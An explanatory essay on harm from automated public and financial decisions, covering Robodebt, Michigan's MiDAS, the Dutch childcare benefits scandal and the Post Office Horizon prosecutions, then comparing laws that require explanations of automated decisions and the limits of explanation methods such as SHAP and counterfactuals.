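Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and a state review of some of them found 93% to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this figure applies to determinations made by the computer system. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that an earlier audit found only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal. Appeals alone would be weak evidence, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the later review found almost the same proportion to be wrong.

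The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency failed to give adequate notice to the people it accused, so many missed their deadlines to appeal.

Claimants sued in 2015. The state fought the case up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the claimants were entitled to compensation. In January 2024, a court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), a small fraction of those accused. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some of the wrongly accused would get nothing from the settlement, because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken their money.

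### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid working parents an advance towards childcare costs, and parents had to pay a share themselves. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and was €200 short on its share could therefore have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

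From 2013 the administration also used a model that learned from past files to score applications for the risk of error. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that high-scoring applications went to an official for manual review, without any information about why the score was high. Without that information, nobody could test the grounds for the score.

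The administration failed in its duty to keep penalties proportionate to the fault. It also failed in its duty not to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million.

Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the number later rose. Some lost their homes or their jobs. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month and promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

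### Horizon: a computer presumed to be right

The Post Office case differs from the others because the law had lowered the standard. Horizon, the accounting system in post office branches, calculated how much cash each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters.

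Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set a test for prosecutors and anyone else relying on computer evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings, they had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

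According to the Solicitors Journal, the Post Office argued for this change when the Law Commission consulted on it, then prosecuted subpostmasters without having to prove that Horizon worked. Defendants could in principle rebut the presumption that it worked, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that they were unlikely to get the evidence they needed without access to the system. Subpostmasters didn't have that access.

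Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after an early version of the Horizon software came into use. The average rose from about 8 a year to about 56. A software fault should have seemed a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in dishonesty among people who run village post offices.

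The truth came out mainly because 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had caused them. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position. Parliament quashed the convictions as a group in May 2024, and those affected can take a fixed payment of £600,000 or have their losses assessed individually.

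### The presumption today

The presumption still applies in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on reforming it, and in early 2026 peers proposed two amendments to replace it. One would have restored section 69. The other, as Parallel Parliament records, would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The peers withdrew both, and the minister preferred to address the issue through court rules.

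Those rules are likely to do less. In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making parties prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly (*Minutes*, 2026). It approved a draft for consultation that would encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence from computer systems, including hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court that someone relies on as true. The Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, leave the hearsay rules unchanged.

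The committee's worry is reasonable, since nearly every prosecution now involves a phone, a camera or a database. But it counts mainly against restoring section 69, because the second amendment would have required proof of reliability only when someone had a reasonable challenge. That amendment's weakness is that defendants may not be able to get into the system they need to challenge, a problem Baroness Kidron raised about any new process in the debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces. Any reform would also have to give defendants access to fault logs and other records.

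A Ministry of Justice press release instead attributes the Post Office miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. That is partly right, because a defendant who knew about Horizon's bugs could have rebutted the presumption. A prosecutor willing to hide the bugs might also have vouched falsely for the system under section 69. But somebody would have had to make that false statement and answer questions about it, whereas under the presumption the Post Office didn't have to say anything about Horizon's reliability.

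France and Germany require more. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, told the Lords that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held back a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

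### How the burden moved

All four institutions let a calculation, a silence or a missing document count as proof, and left the other person to disprove it.

| Case | What counted against the person | What the person needed to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An averaged annual income | Payslips, sometimes years old |
| MiDAS | A discrepancy, or no reply | An answer to a notice they may not have seen |
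| Dutch childcare benefits | A gap in the paperwork | Proof of having paid their full share |
| Horizon | A shortfall on the system | Evidence of a fault in software they couldn't inspect |

Making people disprove debts, rather than making the agency prove them, makes the agency's results look better. Suppose it writes to 100 people, of whom 30 were really overpaid, and that payslips are the only evidence. Half of the overpaid people and half of the others still have theirs. If the agency has to prove each debt, it can recover 15 real debts and no false ones. If people have to disprove them, it recovers all 30 real debts and another 35 from people who owed nothing but no longer had their payslips. Recoveries rise from 15 to 65, and a manager who looks only at the total will think the new system is a success, although more than half of the debts are false.

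Sceptical staff might have noticed the problem, but automation had often removed either the staff or their grounds for objecting. MiDAS could make a fraud finding without anyone reading the file. Dutch officials did read files, but they couldn't assess a risk score that came without reasons. In Australia, though, the people with the power to stop Robodebt carried on despite the legal warnings and run of tribunal defeats that officials had in front of them.

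Appeals couldn't make up for this, partly because there were too many cases. One judge would have needed about 30 years to give each of MiDAS's 53,633 fraud findings a one-hour hearing. Appeals also correct only one result at a time. A tribunal that cancelled one Robodebt left averaging in place for everyone else, including people who paid because they assumed the government had calculated their debt correctly.

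Software should have made it easier to correct the same error across many cases. When fifty clerks misunderstand a rule, a manager has to retrain them all and search the files for their mistakes. When software applies the rule, an agency that loses one case about income averaging can change the calculation everywhere and list everyone affected. Australia's government could have done this after the first few tribunal rulings, but it had no obligation to act on a pattern of defeats.

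### Simple software, serious harm

These failures had little to do with the opacity that dominates the debate about machine learning. Income averaging requires only one division. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and its predecessor, Capture, now the subject of its own appeals, ran on floppy disks. The Dutch risk model is the exception, since it learned from data and its scores were hard to interpret, but it only helped select families for checking. The all-or-nothing rule that ruined them came from people's interpretation of a statute.

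Secrecy mattered more than complexity. A letter that said "we assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have let most of Robodebt's victims spot the mistake at once, even if they still had to find their payslips.

A law aimed only at sophisticated AI could therefore fail to cover another system like Robodebt. The British regulator's draft guidance, for example, reportedly excludes systems that, like Robodebt, only apply a fixed rule. Other public law duties would still apply, as they did in Australia, but the special safeguards for automated decisions might not.

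### Would people have done better?

These four cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often automated systems fail, or whether they fail more often than human clerks. Research on the Durham police's tool, which reportedly predicted reoffending better than experienced officers did, suggests that automation can sometimes improve on human judgment.

Some failures may also stay hidden because only certain cases become public. Robodebt ran for about four years and Horizon prosecutions for about fifteen before a court established what was wrong, even though both had thousands of victims who could compare their experiences. Journalists might never notice a system that wrongly refused a few hundred people.

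A fair comparison would assign similar cases to staff and to software, ideally at random, and have independent reviewers check a sample of both, including cases nobody had appealed. It would count people wrongly accused as well as overpayments missed, and record how many mistakes were still uncorrected a year later. None of the four institutions ran such a test before automating.

Michigan allows a partial comparison between MiDAS and the system it replaced. Two years before MiDAS, state auditors criticised the same agency for the opposite mistake, failing to catch overpayments and fraud. Its staff had been overwhelmed with claims during the recession, and mistakes and fraud had cost the state US$260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The old system was bad too, but its errors mostly cost the state money, while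 those of MiDAS hurt people who had just lost their jobs.

Robert Charette reported on a later and larger review of the agency's fraud findings in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part.

If staff had handled all the cases at their 44% error rate, about 16,500 fewer findings would have been wrong. That estimate is rough, because the cases weren't assigned at random and staff may have received the clearer ones. Staff also worked from what MiDAS had flagged, so 44% isn't the error rate of an office run without software. Still, the comparison suggests that removing people made a bad process considerably worse. But an agency whose fraud findings are wrong 44% of the time shouldn't be making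 them, with or without a person involved.

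## What must people be told when a machine decides?

People's right to the kind of explanation that Robodebt's victims needed depends on which law applies. Some laws require an institution to explain certain decisions whether a person or a machine makes them. Others apply only when software is involved, so people can have a right to an explanation when a model refuses them but not when a clerk does.

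### Reasons from governments

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. The reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to understand why the institution made the decision, and for a court to check whether it was lawful. EU courts apply a similar principle to national authorities carrying out EU law. Automation doesn't change this duty, so an agency that refuses a grant because of a score still has to explain what the score was based on.

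In the United States, the constitutional right to due process requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Two courts have considered how this right applies when the government relies on software whose workings are a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had referred to his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Its developer wouldn't reveal how it weighed the inputs, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not determine a sentence. It also required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge about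 the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

Teachers did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Their school district used the software company SAS's model to rate them by their students' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from what SAS would disclose, and the district didn't check them. A federal court let the teachers' due process claim proceed. It didn't require SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that the district could comply with due process by no longer dismissing teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The district later agreed to do that in a settlement.

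Both courts applied the ordinary standard rather than creating a new right to an explanation for decisions that involve software, but they disagreed about how much a person must be able to check. The Houston court's answer seems better. Correct inputs don't show that a tool weighs them sensibly, and the score may have influenced Loomis's judge even though it wasn't the only ground for the sentence.

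### The American credit letter

Private companies often don't have to give people reasons for their decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

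The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to find the principal reasons in a scorecard. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Here is how that might work for the woman who scored 604 when she needed 620, with made-up figures:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
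| Share of available credit in use | 70 | 110 | −40 |
| Recent applications for credit | 80 | 87 | −7 |
| Time at present address | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| Length of credit history | 94 | 80 | +14 |
| Past repayments | 265 | 245 | +20 |
| Total | 604 | 622 | −18 |

The bank would list her use of available credit first, perhaps followed by her recent applications and time at her address. The commentary also lets lenders compare her with the average applicant, which can change the order of the factors, so two honest lenders could give different reasons for the same score.

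The lender must give the reasons it actually used, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could therefore be enough for the lender to cite "proportion of available credit in use", without disclosing that the model used a stand-in for her missing credit limit.

A lender has the same duty to explain a refusal whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision. The duty still applies when the model is too complicated for the lender to work out why an applicant was refused.

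### Did the guidance on algorithms survive?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used to spell this out. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders can't use complex algorithms if that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form when it wasn't the real one.

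Neither circular is still in force as guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The second was part of the same mass withdrawal, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The bureau could reinstate them, since its notice, quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

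The duty survives because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. An appendix to the regulation already contains the main point of the 2023 circular, that a lender doesn't comply by ticking the closest reason on a form if that wasn't the factor it used. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains that lawyers for refused applicants can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. But applicants have lost a regulator's public commitment to a strict reading of the law. That may matter a good deal in practice, since an applicant who gets a vague letter has little way of knowing that anything was left out.

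### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Europe, the leading case on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. CK then tried to find out why the assessment had gone against her.

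The company told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty even though it had told her nothing more.

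CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account. The Viennese court asked the EU court whether the law required this much disclosure.

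Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. On 27 February 2025 the EU court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

The court rejected both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK needed an explanation she could use to give her side and contest the decision. The company couldn't refuse to give one because its calculations were too complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

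A short explanation is easier to use than the expert's list but harder to check. CK had good reason to want something she could check, because the company had already given her a score that didn't match the refusal. The court required the company to explain the difference between the two results, but didn't give her the formula or other people's scores to test that explanation with.

Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. The judgment also rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. In Houston, by contrast, the scores could stay secret as long as the district didn't dismiss people over them.

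Here automation does add to the duty to explain. If an employee of the phone company had read CK's file and refused her, she could have asked for a copy of her data, but Article 15(1)(h) wouldn't have entitled her to an explanation.

The right also applies to scoring companies that leave the final decision to someone else. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that in *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court treated the credit score itself as an automated decision when a business "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the phone company could have said that it didn't calculate the score, and Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it didn't refuse the contract.

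### Explanations when a person signs off

If a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence and doesn't rely on it heavily, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that an institution makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits, whether or not a person signs off. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and when people can use it depends on the act's timetable for high-risk systems.

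The last part of that duty, which requires the bank to give the main elements of the decision, is useful to applicants. "An AI system gave you a low score and an officer reviewed it" describes the system's role but doesn't explain the refusal. The main elements would presumably include the officer's own reasons, so automation makes the bank explain a human's contribution that it might otherwise have withheld.

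But Article 86 applies only to AI, so it might not cover a simple scorecard whose bands and weights analysts set by hand. The woman's right to an explanation could then depend on how the bank built its scorecard, even though she needs the explanation just as much either way.

### California and Colorado

Two American states have rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them.

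California's rules apply when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. Before or when it collects the data, the business must tell people how the software works, what kinds of information affect its output, how they can opt out and what happens if they do. Afterwards, people can ask how the software processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. Such a reviewer might well help the applicant, but the applicant would lose the right to this explanation.

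Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers more. The bill, from Senator Robert Rodriguez and colleagues, replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It applies whenever software "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the duty. The law also covers software that isn't AI if it uses computation on personal data to produce an output for a decision, with exceptions such as calculators and simple spreadsheets that need human analysis.

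A business covered by the law must tell people beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can get more information about the system and the data, correct factual errors and ask for human review. The business has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

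The statute doesn't expressly require the business to give its reasons, but draft rules that the state's attorney general published in August would. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the business would have to give specific principal reasons, such as "your credit score and length of employment." Citing "our internal policies" wouldn't be enough. The business would also have to disclose any score it used, any inference it made about the person, and the data behind that inference. A business that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law.

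The attorney general, who must adopt final rules by 1 January, revised the draft on 6 October, but businesses still object to it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that several provisions of the October version go beyond the statute. Crenshaw also complains that the attorney general has offered only an informal promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. That complaint is fair, because the promise leaves both careful banks and refused applicants unsure what will happen when a letter is merely vague.

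Another uncertainty is a legal challenge by the AI company xAI. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said the challenge could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

People in Colorado can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the business generally gets 60 days to fix it first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

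Under the August draft, using automation would create a duty to explain job and housing decisions that businesses could otherwise often leave unexplained. The draft would change much less for loans. A lender that already sends a federal credit notice could use it in place of Colorado's description of the decision and add only the information about the system and the applicant's rights.

California's rules may do even less for bank customers. They name lending as a covered activity, but California's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers. Colorado's law applies to data sets that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

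### Australia's privacy policies

Australia imposes a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they make with computer programs and the kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision.

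The rule covers any computer program, so it would have applied to Robodebt, but it probably wouldn't have helped much. The government could have complied by stating that a program used tax and benefit records to identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging or giving anyone an account of their own debt. The disclosure is more useful to journalists and campaigners, who can at least find out that a system exists and ask about it.

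### The duties compared

| Law | What triggers it | What people learn | When | If the institution doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | A refusal of credit, by software or a person | The specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a completed application, or after a request for reasons | The applicant can sue |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Normally within a month of asking | Complain to the regulator or sue |
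| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on certain high-risk AI | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no set deadline | Complain to the authority that enforces the act |
| California | Software that makes a significant decision without human involvement | How the system works, then how it processed their data | Before or at data collection, then on request | State regulators can act |
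| Colorado | Software that materially influences a consequential decision | That software is in use, then its role in the decision | Beforehand, then within 30 days of a bad outcome | Only the attorney general can act |
| Australia | A program that makes, or substantially helps to make, a significant decision | The kinds of data and decisions involved | In a published privacy policy | Complain to the privacy regulator |

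Only the first of these laws applies equally to human and automated decisions. It is also the only one that requires the institution to send specific reasons, or an offer to provide them, after every refusal it covers. Under the GDPR and Article 86, people have to ask, so they must first know or suspect that software was involved. The GDPR requires institutions to disclose solely automated decisions in advance, but people who skip the privacy notice will miss this disclosure.

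### One refusal, two letters

Suppose the woman applies for the same loan in Denver and in Vienna in January 2027, and both banks use the scorecard above without human review. She owes 1,900 on a card with a limit of 6,000, in dollars or euros, so she is using about 32% of her credit. Because the limit wasn't reported, the scorecard divides by her highest-ever balance of 2,000 instead and gets 95%. With the right limit, she would have got 110 points for that factor instead of 70. Her total would have been 644, and both banks would have approved the loan.

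The Denver bank could send this letter under federal law and Colorado's statute, on the approach in the August draft:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. The principal reasons are how much of your available credit you are using, how many times you have recently applied for credit, and how long you have lived at your present address. An automated scoring system made this decision using information from the credit reporting agency named below. The agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your credit report from the agency within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. You can use this link to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. You can also use the link to see and correct your data, or to ask for a person to reconsider our decision where that is commercially reasonable.

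The bank would add the standard federal notice about discrimination, and a credit score if it had used one from the agency. The sentence about the scoring system is a precaution. The August draft would let the bank use its federal notice to describe the decision, but Colorado's statute requires that notice to meet the state's disclosure rules too.

This letter doesn't mention the missing limit. She might notice it if she orders her credit report and knows what to look for. Under the August draft, a business that had no federal notice to send would have to disclose that incomplete information had caused the refusal and say what was missing. The draft's shortcut for lenders doesn't require that disclosure.

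The Vienna bank would have to reply to a request under Article 15(1)(h) with something more like this:

> Our scoring system refused your loan because you scored 604 points and we require 620. No employee reviewed the decision. The system used your current balances and credit limits, recent credit applications, time at your address, length of credit history and past repayments. Your use of available credit counted most against you. One card issuer did not report your limit. When a limit is missing, the system uses your highest past balance instead, which was €2,000, so it calculated that you were using 95% of your available credit. If the issuer had reported a limit of €6,000, you would have scored 644 and we would have approved the loan. You can send us evidence of your limit, give us your view of the decision, contest it, and ask for a person to review it.

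The third paragraph is the one she needs, and the bank might try to leave it out. The EU court suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result could be enough, so the bank might write only that she would have got the loan if she had owed less. That would be true, but it might lead her to pay off a card for no reason. Still, the judgment is better read as requiring the bank to disclose the substitution, because it was part of the procedure "actually applied" to her data.

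## Can today's explanation methods meet that duty?

The Vienna bank's scorecard is a short sum, so the bank could work out that the woman would have scored 644 with the right credit limit. A bank that uses a neural network can also rerun her application with the limit corrected, but it can't tell which inputs mattered by looking at the model. For that it needs separate software that tests the model from outside and either divides the score among the inputs or looks for a change that would have reversed the result. Both kinds of explanation can be accurate and still mislead an applicant about why the bank refused, or leave her unable to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

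### Models that people can read

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) distinguishes between models that a trained person can follow directly and "black boxes", which need a second program to explain them. A trained person can follow logistic regression because its formula gives every input a fixed weight. In a neural network, no single number shows how a borrower's income affected the result.

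Here is a scorecard small enough to check by hand, with made-up weights:

Score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at address

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 8. A man who earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at his address for two years scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses him. On average, applicants earn €40,000, have missed 0.5 payments and have lived at their address for four years, which gives a score of 8 − 1.5 + 4 = 10.5.

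Anyone can see how this model works. It is still possible to give the man two different accounts of why he failed.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the result. The best-known software for this is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It estimates Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among members who had contributed different amounts.

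To calculate them for the man, start with the average applicant's score and switch the inputs to his values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. The size of a move can depend on which inputs have already changed, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. That average is the input's Shapley value. In symbols, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

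where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the man's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values always add up to the gap between his score and the average.

On this scorecard the order makes no difference, so each value is the weight times the man's distance from the average. The values are 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 for income, −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 for missed payments, and 1 × (2 − 4) = −2 for years at address. Together they account for the whole 5.5-point gap.

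Shapley values are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose the bank also takes 4 points off anyone who has both missed a payment and moved house recently. When an applicant who has done both is compared with someone who has done neither, Shapley values split the penalty equally, giving −2 to each input. But the penalty applies only when both are true, so changing either input would gain the applicant all 4 points, not just the 2 attributed to it.

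### Two correct answers to one refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval, without comparing the applicant to the average one. Software usually searches for the smallest such change. It only needs to run the model, so the method takes little computing and lets a bank keep its formula secret.

| Input | The man | Average applicant | Attribution | Value that alone would have won approval |
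|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −2 | €45,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Years at address | 2 | 4 | −2 | 5 |

Attribution ranks the missed payment as the least important factor. Yet without that missed payment he would have scored 8 and got the loan, whereas raising his income to the average would have left him at 7. Both results are correct, but they differ because attribution compares him with the average applicant, while the counterfactual measures his distance from the cut-off.

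The last column also shows three changes that would each have got him the loan. Which change is "smallest" depends on how many euros count as equal to a missed payment or a year at the same address, and there is no mathematical way to decide that.

Attribution has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the comparison. Suppose the bank compares the man with an applicant who only just passed. She earns €35,000, has no missed payments and has lived at her address for one year. His shares become −1 for income, −3 for the missed payment and +1 for his address. The missed payment is now the main reason, and his two years at the address now count in his favour instead of against him. American lenders may use either kind of comparison in their letters.

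### Choosing a convenient explanation

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that leading explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, even outside toy examples, and that users often resort to ad hoc rules to choose between them.

A bank that has several true explanations can pick the one that suits it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give an example from hiring. Kenji would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer could send him only the explanation about experience, which is true and may even describe the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the explanation about race, since race should never have made the difference. That seems right, but he can't rely on that explanation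 unless he finds out about it.

Developers can also rig the explanation. SHAP tests a model on artificial mixtures of different people's data. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could train a model to detect these mixtures and discriminate only against real applicants. A year later, Slack's team showed that developers could also make counterfactuals unstable, so that a tiny difference between two applicants produces very different advice. These experiments don't show that any lender has done this, but they do mean that an auditor shouldn't accept a company's own SHAP chart as proof that its model doesn't use race.

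### Advice that stops working

Even a truthful counterfactual explanation can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again two years later with the $14,000, but by then she is 34 and has a better-paid job.

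She has assumed that a higher income can't hurt her and that being two years older won't matter. Both assumptions would hold for a simple scorecard (ours ignores age). They can fail for a random forest, a common type of model that combines the votes of many branching rules. Its boundary between approval and refusal can be so irregular that $14,000 leads to approval at 32 with the old salary but refusal at 34 with the new one. The bank's advice was a correct counterfactual at the time, but she can't tell from the letter which kind of model the bank uses, and the bank may have replaced it by the time she comes back.

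Günther and colleagues propose that companies attach a card stating how far each explanation holds. In their example, built on an old German credit dataset, an applicant is told to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any higher amount, as long as he doesn't open a current account. A change of job or an extra dependant might also alter the result. The warning about the current account is strange enough to make an applicant or a regulator ask what the model is doing.

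The card is a good idea, but the bank can only make promises that are true of its model. The example uses a single decision tree, whose rules anyone can trace. Günther and colleagues cite an earlier result that attributions such as SHAP are informative only about models that are simple enough. Explanation software may therefore work worst on complex models, which people most need help understanding.

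### Was the refusal a mistake?

So far the applicant has accepted the decision and wanted "recourse", researchers' term for a way to get a different decision next time. Someone who thinks the bank got it wrong needs a different kind of explanation. Huang and Grote point out that useful advice concerns things people can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to provide both the advice and the evidence.

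Testing for discrimination also takes more than one query per trait. A model might refuse a Black woman and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With three suspect traits there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each trait has only one alternative value.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* goes further. In that paper, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine three popular methods and ask what an applicant could prove by showing that an explanation clashes with common sense:

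- Counterfactuals can clash with the idea that similar people should get the same decision.
- LIME, which fits a straight-line formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant, can clash with ideas about direction. It might show, for example, that asking for a bigger loan improves someone's chances.
- Anchors, which look for a set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision, can clash with ideas about what counts as a good enough reason.

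They prove that even if common sense is right in each case, the clash shows only that the model has made an error about the applicant or someone similar. Suppose a bank refuses a man who earns €30,000 and approves an otherwise identical man who earns €30,100. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Since most models make some mistakes, the bank could admit the error and still stand by its refusal.

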